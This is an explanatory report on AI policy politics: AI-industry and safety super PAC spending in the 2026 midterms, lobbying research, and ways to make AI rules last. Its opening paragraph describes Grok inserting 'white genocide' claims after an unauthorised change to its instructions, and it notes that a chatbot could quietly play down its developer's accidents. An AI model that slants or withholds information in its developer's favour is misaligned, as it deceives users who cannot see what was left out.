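A developer can also change its chatbot's answers overnight. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the change was so crude. A slight tendency to play down a developer's accidents would be much harder to catch, because each person's answers are private and nobody else sees what was left out.

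## What do election spending and lobbying buy?

The effects of political advertising fade within weeks, but a donor who helps elect a member of Congress may have an ally there for years. The AI industry and its critics both tried to win such allies in the 2026 midterms. They worked mostly through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.

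Money can influence AI policy in three main ways:

- It can elect allies.
- It can deter legislators, who may avoid a subject if they expect attack advertisements in return.
- It can pay for lobbyists who supply officials with facts, arguments and draft text.

Election results show only whether a donor's candidates won, not what else spending and lobbying achieved. A legislator who drops a bill for fear of a donor's spending leaves no record, and a lobbyist with a good briefing may get a clause changed without voters hearing about it.

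### How often do lobbyists win?

Business lobbyists lose more often than one would expect from their budgets. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, spends nearly $95 million a year on lobbying. *Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying*, an article in American Affairs, describes a study by the political scientist Mark Smith of well over 2,000 issues on which the Chamber had taken a position. He found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Issues that unite all of business often attract voters' attention too, which gives politicians a reason to resist.

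The article also covers work by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, who followed nearly 100 randomly chosen issues in Washington and found almost no relationship between money and policy change. Rich groups often faced other rich groups, and American politics strongly favours existing law. The money may still have had some effect, since spending by two well-funded sides can cancel out.

Smith's finding is bad news for AI companies that want no safety rules, because large majorities of Americans want some. It matters less for narrow questions, such as how many days a developer has to report an incident. Existing law's advantage over proposed changes helps a company that wants to block a federal safety bill, but it hurts one that wants Congress to override state laws, because that would require a new federal law.

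### Access and expertise

In 2006 the political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff described lobbying as a subsidy. In their account, lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by doing work that a small congressional staff can't. AI companies can provide a lot of this help, because they know things about their models that nobody in Congress could find out alone.

A lobbyist's personal connections may matter more than their knowledge of an issue. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues found in 2014 that when a legislator moves to a new committee, lobbyists with ties to that legislator often switch to the issues the new committee covers. But in 2012 Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats in November, which means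 many lobbyists have just lost valuable connections. Companies whose lobbyists understand AI can still offer the new members that expertise.

Donations can help a lobbyist get a meeting. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. Senior officials attended three to four times as often when the group revealed that the members were donors. This kind of influence doesn't require a close race, which may explain why AI super PACs spent money on candidates who were almost certain to win. Matt Sledge suggests in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that the aim may be to have a few friends in Congress who can stop regulation.

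In New York, the industry got a weaker law before any election votes were cast. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul made the sponsors of the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, drop its strictest parts. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that the industry's main super PAC network, Leading the Future, then supported the final version. Fear of the network may have contributed, because it had threatened the bill's author a month before the changes.

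### Who spent money on the midterms?

Three groups of donors spent heavily on AI in 2026, according to *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute (Gage, 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Populist groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, through a nonprofit; its chief executive and some researchers | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors |
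| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Binding safeguards, with support from both parties | Make AI companies' money a liability for candidates |
| Main super PACs | Think Big (for Democrats), American Mission (for Republicans) | Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats), Defending Our Values (for Republicans) | Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together |

The two largest networks are closer on policy than their fights suggest. CNBC reports that both want some regulation and disagree mainly about whether federal law should override state law. Public First's co-leader, Brad Carson, accepts even that if Congress passes comprehensive rules.

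Published totals for the midterms differ widely because they count different things:

- $72.3 million is what AI-focused super PACs had reported spending for or against candidates by 6 November, according to Gage.
- $79 million is another tracker's figure for AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats, which Stan (2026) cites in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.
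- $107 million is what AI-focused PACs had raised by mid-August, according to Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*. At that point they had spent only $55.5 million on federal races.
- More than $200 million is what the two main networks told CNBC they had raised by the end of June, including money held by a nonprofit.
- $250 million includes cryptocurrency companies, in the count by White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

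Of the $72.3 million, the industry's side spent $27.9 million and groups that want stronger rules spent $44.4 million, about 59% more.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The most expensive fight over AI was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a computer engineer and member of the New York State Assembly, had written the RAISE Act. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reports that Leading the Future promised in November 2025 to keep him out of Congress. It then spent about $8 million against him, largely because he had wanted a stricter law than the one Hochul signed.

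According to ArcaMax, the attack advertisements tied Bores to Sam Bankman-Fried, a convicted fraudster whose super PAC had supported Bores in 2022, and asked whether such people should be shaping AI safety for children. They did not argue against AI safety. Public First's advertisements praised Bores for writing the RAISE Act.

Bores's supporters spent more than twice as much as his attackers. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a total of $19 million from super PACs that favour AI safety. Estimates of Public First's share run from $12 million to $15 million. Another of these super PACs got most of its money from one Anthropic employee and one OpenAI employee.

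Bores still lost, finishing second of five candidates on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, who won 39% of the vote. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him, so Leading the Future's money may have made no difference.

Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supports a moratorium on data centres. In his victory speech he told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, thought it reasonable to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

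Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" for Public First but a "strategic victory" for AI safety, because it showed how much money the movement could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". On AI policy, Lasher will probably represent the district much as Bores would have. The $27 million may have had more effect on politicians elsewhere, who could see how much each side was willing to spend.

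### Results in primaries and in November

Both networks had good records in primaries, though many of the candidates they supported were favourites anyway. CNBC reports that by early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won, one had lost and two had yet to run. Public First had lost only one of its 11 races, the one in which it backed Bores.

Money probably does more in a primary than in a general election, because the candidates belong to the same party and voters often know little about them. In 2018 Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections, but they did find effects in primaries.

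Some of the 2026 primaries fit this. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that American Mission paid for nearly half the advertising for Chris Gober, who won a crowded Republican primary. In North Carolina, Public First spent $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, who led by little more than 1,000 votes going into a recount, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). With a margin that small, the spending could have decided the race, but so could many other things.

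The networks were much more cautious about the general election. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, which its candidates won. It entered three competitive races and lost them all. It spent the most of the three on the South Carolina Senate race, between $3.2 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Graham, whom her opponent had nicknamed "Data Center Darline", lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews.

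The table covers the candidates Gage names for each network and leaves out the rest of Leading the Future's safe seats.

| | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

A candidate's party predicted these results much better than the source of the AI money did. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, supported by Leading the Future, beat the Republican Scott Singer, supported by Public First. Public First also supported four Democrats. One of them, Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, ran in San Francisco, where a Republican had almost no chance.

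### Why the Democratic wave hides the effect of money

Nobody can directly observe the effect of campaign spending, because that would require knowing how many votes a candidate would have received without it. Donors also choose which races to fund. If they prefer likely winners, their money looks more effective than it is, and if they prefer candidates in trouble, it looks less effective.

In 1994 the economist Steven Levitt tried to get round this by comparing House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once but spent different amounts. He found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, moved the result by only about a third of a percentage point. But a national swing between the two elections can still distort the estimate, and the swing in 2026 was very large.

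Large spenders with no particular interest in AI also lost. President Trump's super PAC spent $471 million (Political Wire, *Trump’s Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash*, 2026). AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group, put about two-thirds of its spending into races it lost (Zhang, *AIPAC Has Lost Over 30 of Its Midterm Races So Far*, 2026). Leading the Future's three defeats are therefore weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money.

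The wave also inflates the populist groups' record. Gage credits them with defeating 11 of 11 targets, but that counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans. If each of the nine already had an 85% chance of losing, independently of the others, all nine would lose about 23% of the time (0.85⁹) even if the groups spent nothing. That probability would be higher in a wave, which moves the results in the same direction.

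The tenth target was Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles. A swing against Republicans doesn't explain his defeat, but one race can't show whether the money caused it.

### Fairshake's perfect record in easy races

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by cryptocurrency companies. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by difficulty. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

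The industry's most expensive loss was in Ohio, where it spent $64 million to stop the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. Fairshake had claimed credit when Brown lost his seat in 2024, a good year for Republicans. But Brown won in 2026, a good year for Democrats, which suggests that the national mood explains both results better than the money does, and that Fairshake was never as powerful as Congress believed.

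But the belief may have been enough to influence Congress, which in 2025 passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. President Trump also supported the law, so Fairshake can't take all the credit. But if legislators voted for it partly because they feared Fairshake, that fear only had to last until the law passed, because Brown's return to the Senate does not repeal it.

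### Can a super PAC still frighten legislators after losing?

A super PAC can only attack a few people, so its threat weakens quickly as more legislators defy it. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, enough for about two more campaigns like the one against Bores. If only two legislators push for strict AI rules, each can expect an attack, but if 50 do, each has a 4% chance of being targeted.

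Attacks also bring in donations for the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, said he began donating because he did not want a rich group to scare politicians into silence (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). A legislator who takes on the industry can now hope for help on the scale Bores received.

Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode told Politico that Leading the Future was "a genuinely frightening force" before the Bores race but not after it. Calvin wants stricter rules, so he has a reason to reassure politicians who fear Leading the Future. Its behaviour is better evidence. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico in June that it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way, and it later spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

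Ambitious state legislators may still be afraid to write AI laws, because Bores wrote one, became a target and lost. Leading the Future also says it will return in 2028, but it needs new donations to do so, and Hashim and Irwin report that it received none in the third quarter of 2026. Brockman had cancelled a second $25 million gift, partly because OpenAI's staff were angry, and a spokesman for Ron Conway, another founding donor, said Conway regretted giving.

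The populist groups want to frighten candidates too, by making them expect to lose if they accept the industry's money. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that the test was whether such candidates lost and whether people saw AI as a central reason. The threat could work even if people were wrong about the reason. Fairshake gained influence in 2024 from a defeat it may not have caused, and Guardrails Alliance could likewise gain influence from defeats caused by the Democratic wave.

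### Does Anthropic pay for the AI safety movement?

Public First Action, the nonprofit connected to Public First's super PACs, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June. Anthropic had given $20 million of that and has since increased its total to $40 million. Anthropic's share is therefore large but at most half, and outsiders cannot calculate it exactly because the nonprofit does not have to name its donors. Carson says employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also contributed.

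Critics think the spending serves Anthropic's business. Molly White told NPR that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, Michigan Public, 2026). Leading the Future's supporters also argue that regulation protects established companies from newcomers. Many of the proposed rules resemble what Anthropic already does, so it would find them easy to follow.

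On elections, Anthropic replies that its gifts to the nonprofit may pay only for educating the public about AI policy. But this restriction limits campaign spending less than it seems to, because a nonprofit that receives $20 million for education can spend more of its other money on campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to Public First.

The movement's stronger reply is that it has many other donors. Curi reports $48 million in election spending by AI safety groups and individuals, including researchers at OpenAI. Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million by October from donors including technology workers and unions. Leading the Future is at least as dependent on a few people, since three gifts of $25 million made up most of its money.

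Some of the safety movement's other donors are less independent of Anthropic than they appear. Curi notes that Coefficient Giving has close ties to people at the company. Anthropic's employees can donate much more now that the company is publicly traded, but their wealth depends on its share price. This funding is most likely to disappear when advocates want something that would badly hurt Anthropic, such as a long delay to its next model.

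Advocates who rely on Anthropic also face its political opponents. The Trump administration was already in conflict with the company over the Pentagon's use of Claude, and Curi reports that Trump's allies have since begun a new line of attack on it and on safety advocates. Most of the Republicans Public First backed lost in November, which leaves the network with fewer supporters in the president's party. Some Democrats warn that Guardrails Alliance's attacks on members of their party could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI.

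## How can advocates and governments make a lever last, and what are the objections?

Electing an ally can help to pass an AI law, but the law has to survive after the ally leaves office. Governments have faced this problem for centuries, and researchers have studied several solutions. All have drawbacks, some serious enough to be arguments against making AI rules last at all.

### Promises that are expensive to break

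In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £100,000 from lenders in London for one year. He paid the interest but refused to return the money, and the Crown did not repay it until 1628. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, use loans like this to explain credible commitment, a promise that others believe because breaking it would be hard or costly. A ruler has some reason to protect his reputation, since he may want to borrow again. But a king who could lose his throne in a war cares little about loans he might need in ten years, so concern for his reputation fails to protect lenders in emergencies, when they most need it.

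After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxes and could veto and audit the Crown's spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. The government began to set aside a specific tax to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. From 1694 it borrowed through the Bank of England. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have failed and the government would have lost a main source of loans. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, which North and Weingast take as evidence that lenders had come to trust the government.

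*Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox, 2012) reports critics' objections that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688 and that interest rates did not improve sharply afterwards. The interest rate figures partly support the critics. *1689 uncovering the world new institutionalism created* gives the rate on government bonds as still 14% in 1693, five years after the revolution, and it had fallen to 3% only by 1739. England was at war in 1693, which made lending riskier, but lenders probably also wanted to see the new arrangements work for some years before accepting lower rates.

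An AI developer in a close race is in a similar position to a king at war, and Anthropic was in that position when it dropped its promise to stop training. The promise would have been more credible if breaking it had hurt the company immediately. For example, cloud providers could require developers to carry accident insurance, and insurers could cancel the policy of any developer that refused inspections. That developer would then lose its compute without government action.

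This would give insurers a lasting stake in safety rules, but it would also let an insurer's mistake shut down a company. Cloud providers that own shares in developers would probably not demand insurance unless a law made them. Insurers may also refuse to cover the worst accidents. Congress dealt with that problem for nuclear power in 1957 by limiting what plant owners would have to pay, which left the public with part of the risk.

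### Protecting an agency from the next president

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that people who win a new agency design it to resist their successors, because they know they may lose the next election. Wikisum's student notes on his chapter, *The politics of bureaucratic structure*, list methods including detailed laws, professional staff, few political appointees and court-like procedures. But opponents also bargain over the design and ask for appeals and delays that weaken the agency. Moe concluded that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective".

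*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) tested whether such protection helps agencies survive. It followed 416 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 250 had closed by the end of the study. Its model estimates the logarithm of an agency's lifetime, so a feature with coefficient b multiplies the typical lifetime by e^b, other things being equal.

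| Feature of the agency | Coefficient | Typical lifetime multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| Exempt from the White House's budget review | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| Limit on members from one party | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| Fixed terms for its leaders | 0.43 | 1.5 (weak evidence) |
| Run by a board or commission | −0.69 | 0.5 |

A commission on its own therefore tends to be short-lived. With fixed terms and a party limit, its multiplier is 0.5 × 1.5 × 3.2, or about 2.5. Regulators also have a 48% chance of surviving 50 years, compared with 25% for other agencies.

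However, an agency can survive without staying independent. Lewis cites research showing that a president typically needed about two years to appoint enough members to control the National Labor Relations Board.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court made regulators' independence much harder to protect. It ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot stop a president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that presidents can now fire the heads of most independent regulators at will. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Court had already let President Trump fire members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, one of the agencies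 Moe studied.

Lewis's data come from a period when the law protected such officials from dismissal, so his figures for fixed terms and party limits are probably too optimistic for a new federal AI regulator. A president can now dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty. The ruling does not apply to state officials, which gives advocates another reason to give some powers to the states.

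### Money and expert staff

Secure funding can protect an agency from a hostile legislature, but it is little help against the agency's own head. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve, so the bureau did not need Congress to vote on its funding every year. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. But in 2025 the bureau's acting director declined to request more money, and Congress cut the maximum it could draw by nearly half.

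An AI regulator could charge developers fees instead. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so the regulator would depend on the companies it regulates for funding, and losing one could leave it with a shortfall. Legislators would also lose their yearly chance to ask whether it was doing a good job.

Expert staff can keep an agency useful to governments that disagree about its purpose. The Trump administration kept the federal AI institute partly because its staff could test models. But governments have to pay experts high salaries, and the experts may still be lenient with a company they hope to join.

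Appointees sometimes use staff more deliberately to constrain their successors. In *Strategic Subdelegation*, Feinstein and Nou find that appointees often hand decisions to like-minded civil servants in the last months of an administration, and that court doctrine and interest groups can make this difficult to reverse. An outgoing government could do the same with decisions about AI testing. But the next government would have good reason to distrust those civil servants and might get rid of the whole team.

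### Giving people a reason to defend the rule

Some policies last because they create groups that defend them. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) describes how American Civil War veterans organised after Congress made their pensions more generous, and then demanded more. A policy can also help a group recruit. Many older Americans joined the AARP, now a powerful lobby, to buy insurance that covered gaps in Medicare, the public health programme. In Sweden, unions ran the unemployment funds, so workers had a practical reason to join a union.

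AI safety rules mostly protect people who will never know they avoided an accident. Patashnik and Zelizer (2013), in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, observe that policies with such scattered benefits can still last if they pay a group of service providers, who then want to keep the income. Auditors could be such a group. Once Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028, the firms conducting them will have a reason to oppose repeal.

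But auditors would also have a reason to demand more audits even if the audits didn't make models safer. And a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and the firm approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. A regulator could assign auditors instead, but a hostile government could then assign weak ones.

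New rules can also unite their opponents. Pierson cites research on American regulations of the early 1970s that applied to many industries. Companies with little else in common began to lobby together, partly through new organisations such as the Business Roundtable. This may help explain why Colorado's AI law, which affected businesses in many industries, had a harder time than state laws that cover only a few frontier developers. A narrow law provokes less opposition but leaves more AI systems unregulated.

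### Why some reforms unravel

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studies why Congress abandons some reforms soon after celebrating them, looking at fields such as taxes, farm subsidies and airlines.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks but left the procedures for passing tax bills unchanged. Lobbyists could still ask for new breaks every year, and the tax code filled up with breaks again. The 1978 law that deregulated airlines also took advantages away from established companies, but it abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had protected them from competition, so afterwards they had no agency to ask for help.

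A safety law that lets friendly officials grant exemptions freely has the same weakness as the 1986 tax reform. The law's sponsors could require a public vote or a published reason for every exemption, but sensible exemptions would then take longer too.

Support in both parties is not enough to make a law last if people expect to pay before they benefit. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to expand Medicare's coverage and charge the richest pensioners up to $800 extra. Patashnik and Zelizer recount that opponents falsely claimed everyone would have to pay that much. Support collapsed even among poorer pensioners, who had the most to gain, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

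Workers began paying Social Security tax in 1937, but the original law delayed retirement benefits until 1942. Congress moved the starting date to 1940 and increased the payments, which helped the programme become popular. An AI law whose audits start years after it passes could likewise produce something useful sooner, such as a public list of incidents. The drawback of starting early is that nobody has had time to test the rules.

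Winning votes from both parties can make a policy too weak to attract defenders. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was supposed to concentrate money on about a dozen poor cities. To get it through Congress, supporters made 227 congressional districts eligible without increasing total funding, and few places received enough for people there to care when it ended. New York's frontier AI law kept its reporting duties but lost its ban on releasing dangerous models, which may help it last longer but make it less effective.

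Reporting duties have an advantage over most other rules because published reports remain available after a repeal. Journalists, courts and future legislators can still use them, and people may notice when a developer stops publishing. But a company's lawyers will remove anything that could help someone sue, and detailed reports on dangerous capabilities could help attackers.

### Combining levers

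Advocates can also protect themselves by holding several levers. Suppose, for illustration, that each lever has a 0.34 chance of surviving, the figure for an executive order over three elections in the earlier worked example. If two levers survive or fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.66², or about 0.56. If the same event would remove both, the chance stays at 0.34.

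Most real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose an event that would remove every lever has a 50% chance of happening. For each lever's overall chance of surviving to stay at 0.34, its chance of surviving if the event doesn't happen must be 0.68. The chance that at least one of two levers survives is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.32²), or about 0.45.

| Levers held | No shared risk | 50% chance of losing all at once | One event decides all |
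|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Two levers can fail together if they depend on the same party, funder or company. Two executive orders from the same party can end together if an election brings in a president who cancels both. If Anthropic or its employees fund both a campaign group and a research institute, a fall in Anthropic's share price could cost both groups that money. A developer's managers can drop its safety framework and its voluntary outside tests at the same time. A California court order and the EU's rules on frontier models are much closer to being independent of each other, though pressure from Washington could weaken both.

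Splitting effort between two levers may make each one weaker. If they survive or fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is still higher than a single lever's 0.34, as long as each keeps a chance above about 0.19. But some levers only work together, as when an audit is useful only if a regulator can act on the result. Even if each has a 0.34 chance of surviving, the chance that both do is 0.34², or about 0.12, so an advocate should count them as one fragile lever.

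### Rules that outlive their usefulness

Legislators writing rules for a fast-changing technology will make mistakes, and a lasting rule can preserve them. The three state laws on frontier AI apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, developers could match the performance of today's 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁵ operations in a little over two years, and the laws wouldn't cover the new model. As compute gets cheaper, the laws could also cover more and more ordinary models.

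Strict rules can also do harm that nobody notices. *The Digital Gorilla* describes the complaint that tougher American drug reviews after 1962 caused a "drug lag", in which patients waited longer for new treatments. A lasting approval requirement for AI models could similarly delay a useful medical system. The people it would have helped would probably never know, so they could not campaign to change the rule.

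A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, which forces them to reconsider the law. But sunset clauses favour laws with organised supporters. The 1957 limit on nuclear liability was due to expire after ten years, but Congress has repeatedly extended it with the industry's support. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, although most Americans wanted to keep it. AI safety rules resemble the weapons ban more than the nuclear law, so with a sunset clause, developers could get the rules repealed without a vote.

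Review dates are safer than expiry dates for a rule's supporters, because the rule stays in force if legislators do nothing. But legislators may then leave an outdated threshold in place, as California's could by ignoring state officials' yearly recommendations. One compromise would let an agency lower a threshold by itself but require a new law to raise it. A government hostile to the rule could not then quietly exempt everyone, though an overcautious agency could burden small developers for years by lowering the threshold too far.

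### Who controls a protected agency?

An agency that politicians can't easily influence may still give in to the industry it regulates. The Civil Aeronautics Board was an independent commission, yet in 40 years it did not let a single new company join the major airlines. Pierson notes that a group gains power over a policy when the policy depends on information and skilled people the group controls. Frontier developers have the models, most of the experts and many of the tools for testing.

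The democratic objection applies even to an honest agency. Voters who elect a government that promised lighter AI rules can fairly complain when unelected officials refuse to change the rules. The methods for protecting a rule also work for any side. If a law that stopped states from regulating AI had loyal beneficiaries and no end date, it would be just as hard for safety advocates to remove.

Transparency helps with regulatory capture because outsiders can compare an agency's decisions with the evidence. But it doesn't let them replace the officials, and an agency can't publish everything it learns about subjects such as biological weapons. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes dividing oversight among several institutions that check one another. That makes it harder for one company or party to control everything, but gives developers more places to cause delay.

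A more modest approach is to protect the fact-finding and leave decisions to elected officials. The Congressional Budget Office publishes estimates of what bills would cost, but legislators can still pass those bills. An AI testing body could likewise have a duty to publish its findings but no power to stop a release. This answers much of the democratic objection, since voters can punish a government that ignores a warning, though the punishment would come too late to prevent a severe accident.

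### Does the safety movement look like a grab for power?

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, warned AI safety advocates that their methods could provoke the resistance they feared. He called the movement "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it "tends to take actions which significantly increase its power". His examples include raising large sums, gaining influence in governments and companies, favouring like-minded people for jobs, and keeping research or model weights secret.

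Ngo thinks some power-seeking is necessary, and he does not accuse advocates of being selfish. But he thinks outsiders can't easily tell sincere motives from selfish ones when both lead to the same actions, so people judge a proposal partly by who would gain power from it. He cites public criticism of billionaire funding and the rise of an open-source AI movement as examples of the backlash. He also expected the fights to get harder as more people realised how much control over AI was worth.

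The fights did get harder, but this only partly supports Ngo's explanation, because Leading the Future's donors opposed strict regulation of their industry and would probably have spent money against it however advocates behaved. Some readers also objected that OpenAI was seeking far more power than any campaign group. Ngo had acknowledged that AI companies seek power too, but thought the public already expected this of them.

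His criticism matters for durability because many of the methods described here look like attempts to hold on to power. An outgoing government that fills an agency with allies, or an advocate who designs a rule to create loyal auditors, gives opponents a good reason to attack the whole arrangement when they win. Extra protection can make a rule harder to repeal while making more people want to repeal it.

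Ngo suggests working on legitimacy by informing the public and building safeguards that stop anyone, including safety advocates, from gaining too much control. He would also rather have competent officials than officials who already worry about AI, because he expects the dangers to become more obvious. Above all, he wants advocates to stop thinking it is their job to "ensure" a good outcome, since that leads them to try to control everyone else.

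Building a broad coalition is the most practical way to follow this advice. When Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws, nobody could plausibly call them a front for the AI safety movement. Publishing donors' names would also help, especially for groups that take money from Anthropic or its staff.

But coalition partners have their own aims, and people who oppose data centres because of electricity bills may not stay to argue about safety testing. A commenter on Ngo's post later argued that he underestimated how hard it would be to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue in the United States. Advocates need public attention to pass a strong law, but it also gives the parties a reason to take opposite sides.
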